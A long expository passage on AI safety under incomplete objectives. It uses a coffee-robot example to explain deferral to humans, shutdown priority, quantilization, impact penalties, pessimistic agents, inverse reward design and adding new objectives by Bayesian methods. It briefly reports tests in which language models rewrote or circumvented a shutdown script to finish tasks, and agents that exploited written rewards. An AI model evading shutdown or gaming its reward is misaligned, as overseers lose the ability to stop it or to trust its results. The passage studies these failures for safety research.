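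Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without lowering the payoff if it knows nothing relevant that the person does not, and that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing that it does not. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or letting the AI send more messages can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing the person the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then runs one type of code without asking. Extra messages guarantee that deferring is among the best policies only if they let the AI report everything it has observed. The results assume that asking is free and that the game lasts a single round.

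When a value learner is missing an objective, its description of a plan can omit information the person needs. The person knows that height matters, and the robot has the joint positions that determine where the cup will go. But if the robot describes its plan using only its own features, it will report the path length and the distance from the laptop and omit the height. The person will then approve plans they would have refused had they known the height, and deferring to them will be no better than acting without asking. A designer can avoid much of this by having the robot show the plan, for instance as an animation of the arm, instead of summarizing it, so that people can notice things its features don't represent.

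### People who cannot rank the options

The 7 − 13*e* calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people for whom two options are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. If the AI makes such a person choose, they may pick differently on different days.

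Suppose a person can't rank a quick noisy trip against a slow quiet one and answers more or less at random. If asked twice, they will contradict themselves half the time. A robot that assumes there is a right answer can explain this only by an error rate of 50%. That is above the 46% limit, so the robot stops consulting the person, even though they made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they cannot choose, and having the robot learn several utility functions per person instead of one. This also helps a learner with a catch-all hypothesis, which would otherwise treat inconsistent answers as evidence of a missing objective even when all the person's competing wishes are on its list.

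Benavoli and colleagues also rebuild the original game so that the robot learns from a set of the person's past choices. They criticize the 2017 game-theoretic analysis for modelling an irrational person as one who tries to minimize their own utility. In their version, the person merely fails to distinguish options of similar value. They prove that the robot will defer to such a person only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's utility. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while three that kept approximate probabilities sometimes did. If messages carry any penalty, a robot without uncertainty bypasses even a faultless person. The theorem assumes that both sides know the prior, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work, calls unlikely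 in real applications.

A robot that learns this way is uncertain only about utilities its model can express, so it still needs the spread of payoffs under the catch-all hypothesis.

Benavoli and colleagues' other proposal would make obedience independent of all these numbers by giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority. The robot would first compare options by whether they respect the instruction and consider its task only to break ties, so no gain on the task could justify evading a shutdown. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or circumvented a shutdown script to finish their tasks.

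Some arguments that shutdown is hard to secure assume that an agent is indifferent to whether it tried to interfere with the shutdown button, provided the outcome is the same. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably care whether it had tried to evade an order. It acknowledges that this gives no reassurance about agents that care little for human preferences.

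Both proposals suit a robot with an incomplete list of objectives, because "stop when told to" is easy to represent even when the reason for the order is not. The coffee robot can obey a person who stops it for carrying the cup too high without having any concept of height. But Benavoli and colleagues admit that this preference is hard to learn from data, so designers would probably have to build it in. They would also have to decide whose orders count, or the toddler in the self-driving car would get lexical priority too. A robot that obeys orders also won't necessarily ask for them, and someone who is out of the room when the arm lifts the cup cannot tell it to stop. The designer therefore still needs a rule for when the robot should seek a decision, as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's agent does when it hands control to a human mentor.

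## Decision rules with guarantees that cover missing objectives

Deferring to a person still requires the designer to guess the residual credence, the payoffs under the catch-all and the person's error rate. Some researchers avoid these guesses by giving the agent a rule that limits the damage whatever the unlisted objective turns out to be, instead of having it simply maximize expected utility over the listed objectives. Each rule replaces the residual credence with another assumption, such as that people's ordinary behaviour is acceptable.

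### Sampling from trusted behaviour

An AI whose utility function covers only making money on the stock market has no reason to avoid a plan that crashes the market. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses this example to introduce quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, written $\gamma$, such as the ways people normally do the task. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to $\gamma$. At $q = 1$ it imitates people. As $q$ approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the best action that people take.

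Suppose office workers have guided the coffee robot's arm by hand on 1,000 recorded trips. With $q = 0.1$, the robot scores every trip using its probabilities for A and B, keeps the best 100 and replays one of them at random.

The guarantee follows from how often the quantilizer can choose any one action. The actions it keeps make up a fraction $q$ of the distribution, so it has to divide their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to one. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and the rest get zero. So for every action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ satisfies

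$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now take any cost function $c$ that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is $1/q$ times the expected cost of the trusted behaviour. If people's ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1.

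The proof assumes nothing about $c$ except that it is never negative, so nobody has to write the function down, and the robot needs no feature for whatever causes the cost.

The guarantee can still be weak. If the cost is 1 when somebody gets scalded and 0 otherwise, the trusted figure is one scald per thousand trips, and the bound allows up to one in ten. The quantilizer reaches that limit only if every scalding trip is in the top 1%. If scalds are unrelated to the ranking, the quantilizer causes them as often as people do.

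Suppose the workers, who want the cup low, carried it high on only 5% of the recorded trips. At $q = 0.1$ the robot carries it high on at most 50% of its trips, and on about 5% if height is unrelated to the score. The robot still has no feature for height, but it copies whole recorded movements, and the workers' preference for a low cup affected how they moved the arm. If the software instead stored each trip only as a path length and a distance from the laptop, a planner would have to choose the height, and the bound would not apply to that choice.

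A maximizer has no comparable guarantee. If people take the action it chooses one time in a million, its hidden cost can be a million times theirs, and if people never take that action, there is no limit. Quantilization also gets the most utility of any rule that respects the limit for every cost function. A rule that gave some action more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability would break the limit for a cost function that is positive only for that action. Rules that respect the limit must therefore cap each action's probability at $\gamma(a)/q$, and quantilization gets the most utility under these caps by giving the best actions their maximum probability first.

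### Using the residual credence to choose *q*

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true reward into a written reward $U$ and a hidden part. He assumes that people who demonstrate the task lose at most $k$ on the hidden part, on average, so the demonstrations must largely respect whatever the written reward leaves out. If the hidden part can only lower the true reward, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average written reward minus $k/q$.

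This formula offers a use for the residual credence $r$. If there is a hidden loss only when the catch-all is true, the guarantee becomes the average written reward minus $rk/q$. Suppose the scores of the recorded trips are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that the top fraction $q$ averages $10 - 5q$. The robot should then maximize

$$10 - 5q - \frac{rk}{q},$$

which gives $q = \sqrt{rk/5}$. With $k = 1$, a residual credence of 48% gives a $q$ of about 0.31, a credence of 10% gives 0.14, and a credence of 1% gives 0.045. The more the robot doubts its list, the less selective it becomes.

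When the catch-all gave every action the same value, the residual credence had no effect on which action was chosen. Here it matters, because the calculation assumes that hidden harm is concentrated where the robot selects hardest. The designer still has to supply $k$, but can estimate it by asking people how much they disliked ordinary trips, without having to find out which concerns are missing from the list.

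### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The guarantee treats the hidden part as a pure loss. Suppose instead that half of the recorded trips have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden loss of 10, so the hidden effects average to zero. If the harmful trips have the higher written scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ chooses only those and loses 10 every time. The bound on cost still holds, because it allows the average loss to double, here from 5 to 10, and doesn't count the benefits that used to balance the losses.

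Carey finds that quantilization has the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited. If hidden losses are limited but benefits are not, either plain optimization or plain imitation does better than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. A desk robot probably belongs to the first case, since the way it moves a cup across a desk has no enormous hidden benefit. An AI whose decisions have large and distant consequences is harder to classify.

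MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the shorter half of the recorded trips pass behind one worker's chair. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ passes behind the chair every time. If the worker minds each pass separately, the total annoyance at most doubles, as the bound guarantees. But if the worker minds only an unbroken run of ten passes, people would produce one in about 1 of every 1,024 sets of ten trips, while the robot would produce one in every set.

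When a cost depends on a whole sequence of choices, the factors multiply. To keep the total factor at 10 over 250 trips, choosing separately on each, the robot would need a $q$ of about 0.99. It could then discard only the worst 1% of options on each trip, which is hardly different from imitation.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a written reward that missed something the designer wanted. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its reward was how far right it got. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the designer did not want the player to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901 recorded games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

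Agents trained to maximize the written reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. However, only the hopping robot with $q = 0.01$ clearly outperformed an agent that imitated people, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden part of its reward could only be a loss. The quantilizers learned from samples of human play, so they only approximated the distribution that the proofs assume.

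The reference page *Quantilization* calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, comes close to it. A model produces $N$ outputs and a scoring system keeps the highest-scoring one. The chosen output's cost is at most the total cost of all $N$, so its expected cost is at most $N$ times that of a single output. This is the quantilizer's bound with $N$ in place of $1/q$.

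*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses how much such selection can gain when the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve. Even a selector that could see true quality would gain, on average, at most $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations by choosing among $N$ outputs. Going from 10 outputs to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, from about 1.5 standard deviations to 3.2, but raises the limit on hidden cost a hundredfold. The paper recommends selecting outputs pessimistically rather than picking the highest score.

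### Keeping other goals within reach

A robot may do lasting harm without anyone having listed the thing it damages. Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. In simplified form, the agent's reward for action $a$ becomes

$$R(a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,Q_i(a) - Q_i(\text{do nothing})\,\right|,$$

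where $Q_i(a)$ is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The auxiliary goals can be arbitrary. Suppose the coffee robot can save time by knocking a potted plant off the desk. This short route is worth 10 and a detour is worth 8. Each auxiliary goal scores every possible arrangement of the desk at random, so some of them favour arrangements with the plant upright. Knocking the plant off changes how well the robot could achieve these goals by 3 on average, and the detour changes it by 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting these penalties leaves the short route worth 7 and the detour 7.8, so the robot takes the detour even though it was never told that people value the plant.

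In small gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares on a board, Turner and colleagues found that agents with randomly generated auxiliary goals avoided side effects that their rewards did not mention. A follow-up in the same year used larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects with a modest loss in performance. Both sets of results are six years old and come from game-like simulations.

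Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete objective is harmless if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant. The penalty is a way to attempt this without naming the attributes, but it works only for attributes that affect what the agent can do afterwards. If the agent carries a cup high and then sets it down, every auxiliary goal is as achievable as before, so the penalty is zero even if people mind how the cup was carried. The penalty for running a noisy motor is zero for the same reason.

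The rule discourages the robot from gathering more resources or control than its task needs, but it also penalizes beneficial changes, such as clearing a cluttered desk that people would like cleared.

### Taking the worst case over likely worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to models of the world. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the human reliability discussed earlier.) It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.

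Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it also has a mentor, a person or policy known to be safe. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

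Their main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that a sufficiently efficient program could detect from the record of what the agent has observed and done. Imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever. If the twin starts with prior probability $w_E$, the theorem reduces to

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

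The event may still happen for the first time on a step when the mentor is acting.

The proof depends on the twin, which predicts every observation as well as the true world does until $E$ happens. Before then, no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true world's. The true world's probability has at most a $1/n$ chance of ever dropping to $1/n$ of its starting value. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

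The threshold $\beta$ has to be very high. If the twin's prior is one in a thousand, $\beta = 0.95$ gives no guarantee, because the subtracted term is 50. A 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999$. No single $\beta$ covers every event, because some twins have far smaller priors than others. The agent ignores the least probable $1 - \beta$ of its models, and the urn example showed how harmful that can be when an improbable theory is true. Cohen and Hutter suggest that starting with a long period of mentor-led actions could raise the relevant probabilities.

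The title refers to unknown unknowns, and designers don't have to know which events would be bad. But the proof assumes that the agent's set of models contains the true world. The set also contains the twin, because it includes every model that a program within certain limits on time and memory could compute. The agent can therefore represent the dangerous events: for each one, it already has a model in which that event is a disaster, but nobody has told it which of these models to take seriously. If no model in the set matches the real office, the proof doesn't apply, because it builds the twin from the model of the true world.

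Cohen and Hutter point out that the assumption is harmless if the set includes every world a computer could simulate, but no machine could then calculate the probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant described the same trade-off for agents smaller than their world.

The person in the off-switch game had to judge the robot's plan, whereas the mentor acts directly by carrying the cup. Cohen and Hutter remark that a mentor might fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet still be very unlikely to take those actions by accident.

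As time goes to infinity, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands a decision to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite-time results, and they think strong ones are impossible in general because some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover. The agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. They also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

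One of their examples shows a gap like the one in repeated quantilization. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time, an overall pattern that has no precedent even though each single action does. An observer who would almost never suspect the mentor of using a biased coin is certain to eventually suspect the agent of it.

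### Avoiding the lava nobody mentioned

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a worst case over objectives instead of worlds. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but the deployed robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention.

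The robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and assumes she is more likely to write a reward the better it works on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so she would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or loved it. Her reward therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the weight on lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still walk into it. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for a lava square equally likely. Each step has a reward of −1, the direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and the way around takes eight steps. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward values the direct path at −4 and the way around at −8, and walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and plan for the worst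 of them. If the sample includes −10, the direct path scores −14 and the robot goes around.

In their test, Alice wrote the reward for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to use it on maps that were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered the lava. When the robot had a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, it avoided the lava far more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally. It also avoided the lava when one sensor read it as the target and another read it as grass, by heading for the target that both sensors recognized.

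The harder experiments are closer to the case of a missing feature, because the robot had no indicator for lava. It saw only 50 raw measurements per square, whose values depended on the terrain. When Alice's reward was a formula fitted to raw measurements from 1,000 examples each of grass, dirt and target, the robot avoided lava nearly as well as before, because lava produces different measurements and a reward that penalizes them fits Alice's tests as well as the one she wrote. When her reward instead used the output of a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

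So the robot can represent a dislike of lava even though nobody gave it the concept. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They add that if the robot saw each terrain type only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably none of its possible rewards would come close to the true one.

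Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to a feature of every path doesn't affect an agent that maximizes expected reward, but it can change which path has the best worst case. The researchers compared three reference points and got the best results when they measured each path against the robot's average behaviour on Alice's maps. They suspected this worked because the new maps were still quite similar to hers. The drawback of the method is that the robot avoids everything new, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking Alice about the uncertain features would recover some of this loss.

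### Comparing the four rules

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs | Omissions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | People's ordinary behaviour has little hidden cost | The best available actions, and much of the guarantee when choices repeat | Anything that shows in the recorded actions, even without a feature for it |
| Attainable utility preservation | Harm to people also changes the agent's own options | Large changes that people would welcome | Lasting damage |
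| Pessimistic agent | The true world is among its models, and the mentor is safe | Computation that no real machine can do in general | Events that have never happened and that its models can detect |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | The prior includes something close to the true reward | Good novelties as well as bad ones | Features that the robot measures but its tests never varied |

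Only quantilization has a proof that covers the third kind of omission, an objective the robot cannot represent. It has this advantage because the people who supplied the trusted behaviour knew what they wanted while they were moving the arm. Tasks that people have never done, or do badly, lack this source of trusted behaviour. The pessimistic agent and the lava robot cover the untested kind of omission, and attainable utility preservation covers any kind, as long as the harm is lasting enough to restrict the robot.

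The designer must also choose a number for each rule, such as $q$, $\lambda$ or $\beta$, and inverse reward design needs a prior. These numbers are no easier to justify than a residual credence, but in choosing them the designer decides something more practical, namely how far the robot may depart from what has been acceptable so far. Worst-case planning also settles choices between options that DiGiovanni's method leaves unranked.

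The cup example shows how much depends on what counts as acceptable so far. Suppose the robot has always carried the cup high, and the person beside it wants it low. Carrying it high has a precedent, so the theorem about unprecedented events no longer applies. A lava robot that measures height but never varied it in testing will keep the cup at its testing height. Attainable utility preservation does not favor either height. A quantilizer will usually carry the cup low if its trusted distribution consists of trips that people guided, but always high if the designer used the robot's own past trips.

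The designer can partly fix that last case by adding corrected trips to the distribution. Suppose it holds 1,000 of the robot's own trips, all high, and the designer adds 250 trips on which people pushed the arm down, recording the corrected path. Low trips now make up 20% of the distribution. The score ignores height, so if low trips are otherwise as good as high ones, the robot will carry the cup low about one time in five, even though it has no feature for height.

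## Adding a newly conceived objective to the model

Suppose the person beside the coffee robot explains that they pressed because they want the cup carried low. The designer can now add a height feature and an objective, L, "keep the cup low". The robot needs a probability for L, but it has already updated on the three presses that support L. Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when an agent comes to consider a hypothesis it could not express before.

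### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a hypothesis

Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, describes Bayesian learning as ruling out possibilities and scaling up the probability of the rest. Such learning cannot give probability to a hypothesis outside the model, just as it cannot raise a prior of zero. This is called the problem of new theories, and Charles Chihara in 1987 and John Earman in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) both discussed it as a difficulty for Bayesian accounts of science.

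The designer can simply insert the hypothesis by hand, but then runs into the problem of old evidence, which Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, made famous. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, and physicists still found the argument enormously forceful. Bayes' rule gives it no force at all. Someone who is already certain of the evidence $E$ gives it a probability of 1, whether or not the theory $T$ is true, so

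$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T).$$

The robot is just as certain of the three presses, because they are in its log. If the designer now gives L a probability and conditions on the presses again, the probabilities do not change.

Glymour expected some Bayesians to answer that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". He thought this beside the point, since Bayesians want to explain how real scientists reason. Scientists do encounter novel theories, just as AI designers encounter objectives they had not thought of.

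A more promising answer is to use the probability that $E$ had before anyone observed it. Glymour accepts this for a coin that someone has just tossed three times, but he could find no such moment for Mercury. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890. Both truncated an infinite series without proving that it converged, so a mathematical error remained a possible explanation until Eric Doolittle reached nearly the same figure as Newcomb by another method in 1912. The robot's case is closer to the coin, because its presses have timestamps and the designer can reload the probabilities the robot held just before the first press.

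Reloading them is not enough, because the update also requires the probability of $E$. Glymour notes that this can be computed by summing $E$'s probability under each rival theory, weighted by the theory's prior. The sum also includes a term for the catch-all, the possibility that none of the rivals is right, and omitting it can produce a "probability" above 1. With priors of 0.45 each, A (the short path) and B (a path clear of the laptop) together contribute 0.00405 to the probability of the three presses. If L had a prior of 0.04 and gave each press a probability of 0.8, its numerator in Bayes' rule would be 0.0205, and dividing that by 0.00405 would give L a "probability" of about 5.

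Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, concludes that Bayesian theory deals successfully with new theories, because it can specify what sorts of method should assign their probabilities and allows the old probabilities to change as a result. Even if Maher is right, a designer still has to choose a method for assigning a probability to the new objective.

### Shaving a hypothesis off the catch-all

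Earman discussed a method he called shaving off. A newly formulated theory receives part of the catch-all's probability, and the rest stays with a smaller catch-all. The priors of the older theories do not change.

Open-minded Bayesianism turns this into a procedure for using old evidence. The food inspector, whose five dishes all tested positive, began with equal priors for a clean kitchen (1% of dishes infected) and a dirty one (20%). The probability of five positive results is 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is dirty. Her posterior probability that the kitchen is clean is therefore about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which makes a dirty kitchen more than three million times as probable.

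To add her suspicion that the test strips are contaminated, she restarts her calculation from before the first dish, takes the new hypothesis's prior from the catch-all's, and gives all three named hypotheses equal priors. Contaminated strips give the five results a probability of 1, so after she updates on those results again, contamination is 1 / 0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a dirty kitchen. The dirty kitchen is still more than three million times as probable as the clean one, but its probability among the named hypotheses has fallen from almost 100% to about 0.03% without her testing another dish.

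Equal priors overstate the chance that the strips were contaminated. If she had given that explanation a prior of one in a thousand and split the rest between the other two, its posterior would still have been about 86%. Contaminated strips and a dirty kitchen would be equally probable only if the prior for contaminated strips were about one in 6,250, so her conclusion holds for a wide range of reasonable priors.

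All these figures are conditional on one of the three hypotheses being right, because the vocal form of the theory assigns no numbers to her remaining catch-all. The coffee robot needs numbers for its catch-all because it has to choose an action.

### Replaying the three presses

The designer moves 0.04 of the catch-all's original 0.10 probability to L and leaves 0.06 in the catch-all, which keeps its flat likelihood. Under L, the designer sets the chance of a downward push at 0.8, the same as the chance of a push that shortens the path under A.

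| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of each press | After three presses, without L | After three presses, with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short path) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| B (clear of the laptop) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| L (cup low) | 0.04 | 0.8 | – | 0.77 |
| Catch-all | 0.10, then 0.06 | 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The numerators in the last column are 0.00045 for A, 0.0036 for B, 0.0205 for L and 0.0022 for the remaining catch-all, and they add up to 0.0268. B is eight times as probable as A whether or not the model includes L.

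The robot can now do what the person wants. Suppose carrying the cup low is worth 1 if L is true and 0 otherwise, and stopping is still worth 0.6. With a probability of 0.77 on L, the robot lowers the cup, because the expected value of doing so is 0.77.

Shaving L off the catch-all should leave L with no more probability than the whole catch-all had. In the last two columns, however, the whole catch-all has 0.48 after the presses, while L alone has 0.77. If L made up 40% of the old catch-all and gave three presses a probability of 0.512, the old catch-all should have given them at least 0.4 × 0.512, or about 0.20. The flat rule gave them 0.037. Naming L therefore not only divided the catch-all but also showed that its likelihood had been too low. Until L was named, the robot underestimated the chance that its list was missing an objective. The vocal form avoids this contradiction because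 it never assigns that likelihood a number.

The replay also depends on what the robot stored. If it had recorded only whether each push moved the cup towards or away from the laptop, the log would contain nothing that L could explain. A designer who expects to add objectives later should therefore keep the raw forces and positions, even those that no current feature uses.

### Counting the presses twice

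The designer chose 0.04 after seeing the presses. If the presses influenced the choice, the calculation uses them once to set the prior and again to update it.

Suppose the designer has records of fifty missing concerns from similar offices, and six of them were about height. Those records suggest giving L 12% of the catch-all's probability, or 0.012. Three presses then raise L to about 46%, and the robot stops and asks instead of lowering the cup. If the designer instead takes the probability produced by the presses as the new prior and updates on the same presses again, L reaches 95%, and the robot acts on evidence that has been counted twice.

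Double counting can also enter through the likelihood. If the designer had written 0.5 instead of 0.8 for the chance of a press under L, the original prior of 0.04 would have led to a posterior of 44%. Someone who has just watched three presses in a row may be tempted to write 0.95. Reusing the 0.8 from A partly protects against this, because the designer had settled on it before the presses.

The inspector faces the same temptation, and proponents of her method answer that she can set a prior retroactively from base rates, such as how often a batch of strips turns out to be contaminated. A designer with no records could ask a colleague who has not seen the log to divide up the catch-all's probability. Another safeguard is to wait for new evidence, which is often easy to get. With a prior of 0.012, a fourth press raises the probability of L from 46% to 73%, and the robot can then lower the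 cup without relying on the designer's impression of the first three.

### Smaller shares and revolutions

One of Earman's complaints about shaving off was that later theories get smaller and smaller initial probabilities, until a new theory has hardly any chance. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new objective takes 40% of what is left, the first gets 0.04, the second 0.024 and the tenth about 0.0004. Two equally sensible objectives can start with very different probabilities just because someone thought of one first.

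How much harm this does depends on how sharply an objective predicts what people do. L becomes as probable as B after two presses if it was the first objective added, and after six if it was the tenth. The four extra presses would irritate the person but would not keep the robot wrong forever. However, an objective that predicts behaviour only slightly better than the others, or that people rarely have occasion to express, could keep a negligible probability for years.

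Open-minded Bayesianism avoids the complaint by giving the catch-all no definite value, so it cannot run out. A designer who needs a number can refill the reserve instead. If a new count of corrections suggests that 5% of the probability should still be on unlisted concerns, the designer scales down the probabilities of all the named objectives by the same factor to make room. Like adding L, this is not conditioning on evidence, but it keeps the named objectives in the same proportions and stops the order of discovery from determining how much probability they get.

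Earman also objected that shaving off assumes that the old hypotheses and evidence keep their meanings, whereas in a scientific revolution a radically new theory changes the terms in which scientists describe their evidence. He rejected the idea that Bayesians could treat every withdrawal from the catch-all as a revolution and confine their theory to the normal science in between, because revolutions would then, in a phrase Aronowitz quotes, "occur with monotonous frequency".

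Adding L is an ordinary change, because A and B keep their meanings and the presses still count as corrections. The designer might instead discover that the person was never correcting the arm, only leaning on it to reach a drawer. The presses then shouldn't raise the probability of any objective, and the designer has to rewrite the likelihoods in every row of the table, which reserving probability doesn't help with.

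### Keeping the old ratios

Economists have a general rule for awareness growth that does not need a catch-all. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) covers the discovery of new consequences, new actions, and new links between the two. Its example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors were familiar with both the bowls and the fever but did not imagine that one could contribute to the other.

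When the set of possibilities expands, each old one loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Conditioning does the opposite, removing possibilities and sharing out their probability in proportion among the rest, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism". The rule follows from assuming that discovering a new possibility L does not change how someone compares bets on old possibilities A and B. If they were indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if B is true and a bet that pays 8 if A is true, they considered B eight times as probable as A, and they must still do so after discovering L.

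The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add a condition that determines more of the probabilities. Take someone who is sure that one action has its usual outcome and considers two outcomes possible for another, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. They discover that the first action can also have a new outcome, with probability 0.1. If the two actions are independent, the four combinations of outcomes get 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. But the person must still learn the 0.1 some other way. A numerical catch-all at least limits the new possibility's probability, since L could not have taken more than 0.10.

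There is little evidence that people follow the rule. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others whose results are consistent with it. They also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who argue that the theory makes no singular predictions about observable choices when someone discovers a new consequence.

Whether people *should* follow it is a separate dispute. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not require it in general. In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This lowers the probability of an affair, both absolutely and relative to the probability that they are merely good friends.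 In a milder example from Aronowitz, you find pears in the fridge and suspect that your roommate went shopping. Then it occurs to you that the pears might come from a farm, and your roommate only ever shops at a big supermarket. Dividing pears into two kinds has lowered the probability that your roommate went shopping relative to the probability that nobody did.

The coffee robot has the same problem once the designer allows for people having more than one wish. The model treated L as an alternative to A and B, but a person may want the cup low *and* clear of the laptop. Suppose one person in ten wants it low, whatever else they want. This example leaves out the catch-all to keep the calculation short.

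| What the person wants | Prior | Chance of each press | After three presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path only | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Clear of the laptop only | 0.45 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Short path, cup low | 0.05 | 0.8 | 46% |
| Clear of the laptop, cup low | 0.05 | 0.8 | 46% |

The robot is now about 93% sure that the person wants the cup low. It gives the laptop 53% and the short path 47%, so their ratio has dropped from 8 to about 1.1. This is better than keeping the ratio at 8. The presses had favoured B only because a stray press was slightly less unlikely under B, and that no longer matters once the robot can attribute the presses to a wish for a low cup. Combined wishes are the normal case for robots that represent an objective as a weighted sum of features, because a new feature can be combined with any weighting of the old ones.

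The replay still starts from equal priors for the laptop and the short path, so a defender of fixed ratios could apply the rule to the robot's probabilities before the presses and then update on the presses. That works if wanting the cup low is independent of the other wishes. But if people who worry about the laptop are also more likely to want the cup low, because both come from a fear of spills, thinking of height may give the designer a reason to revise the priors too.

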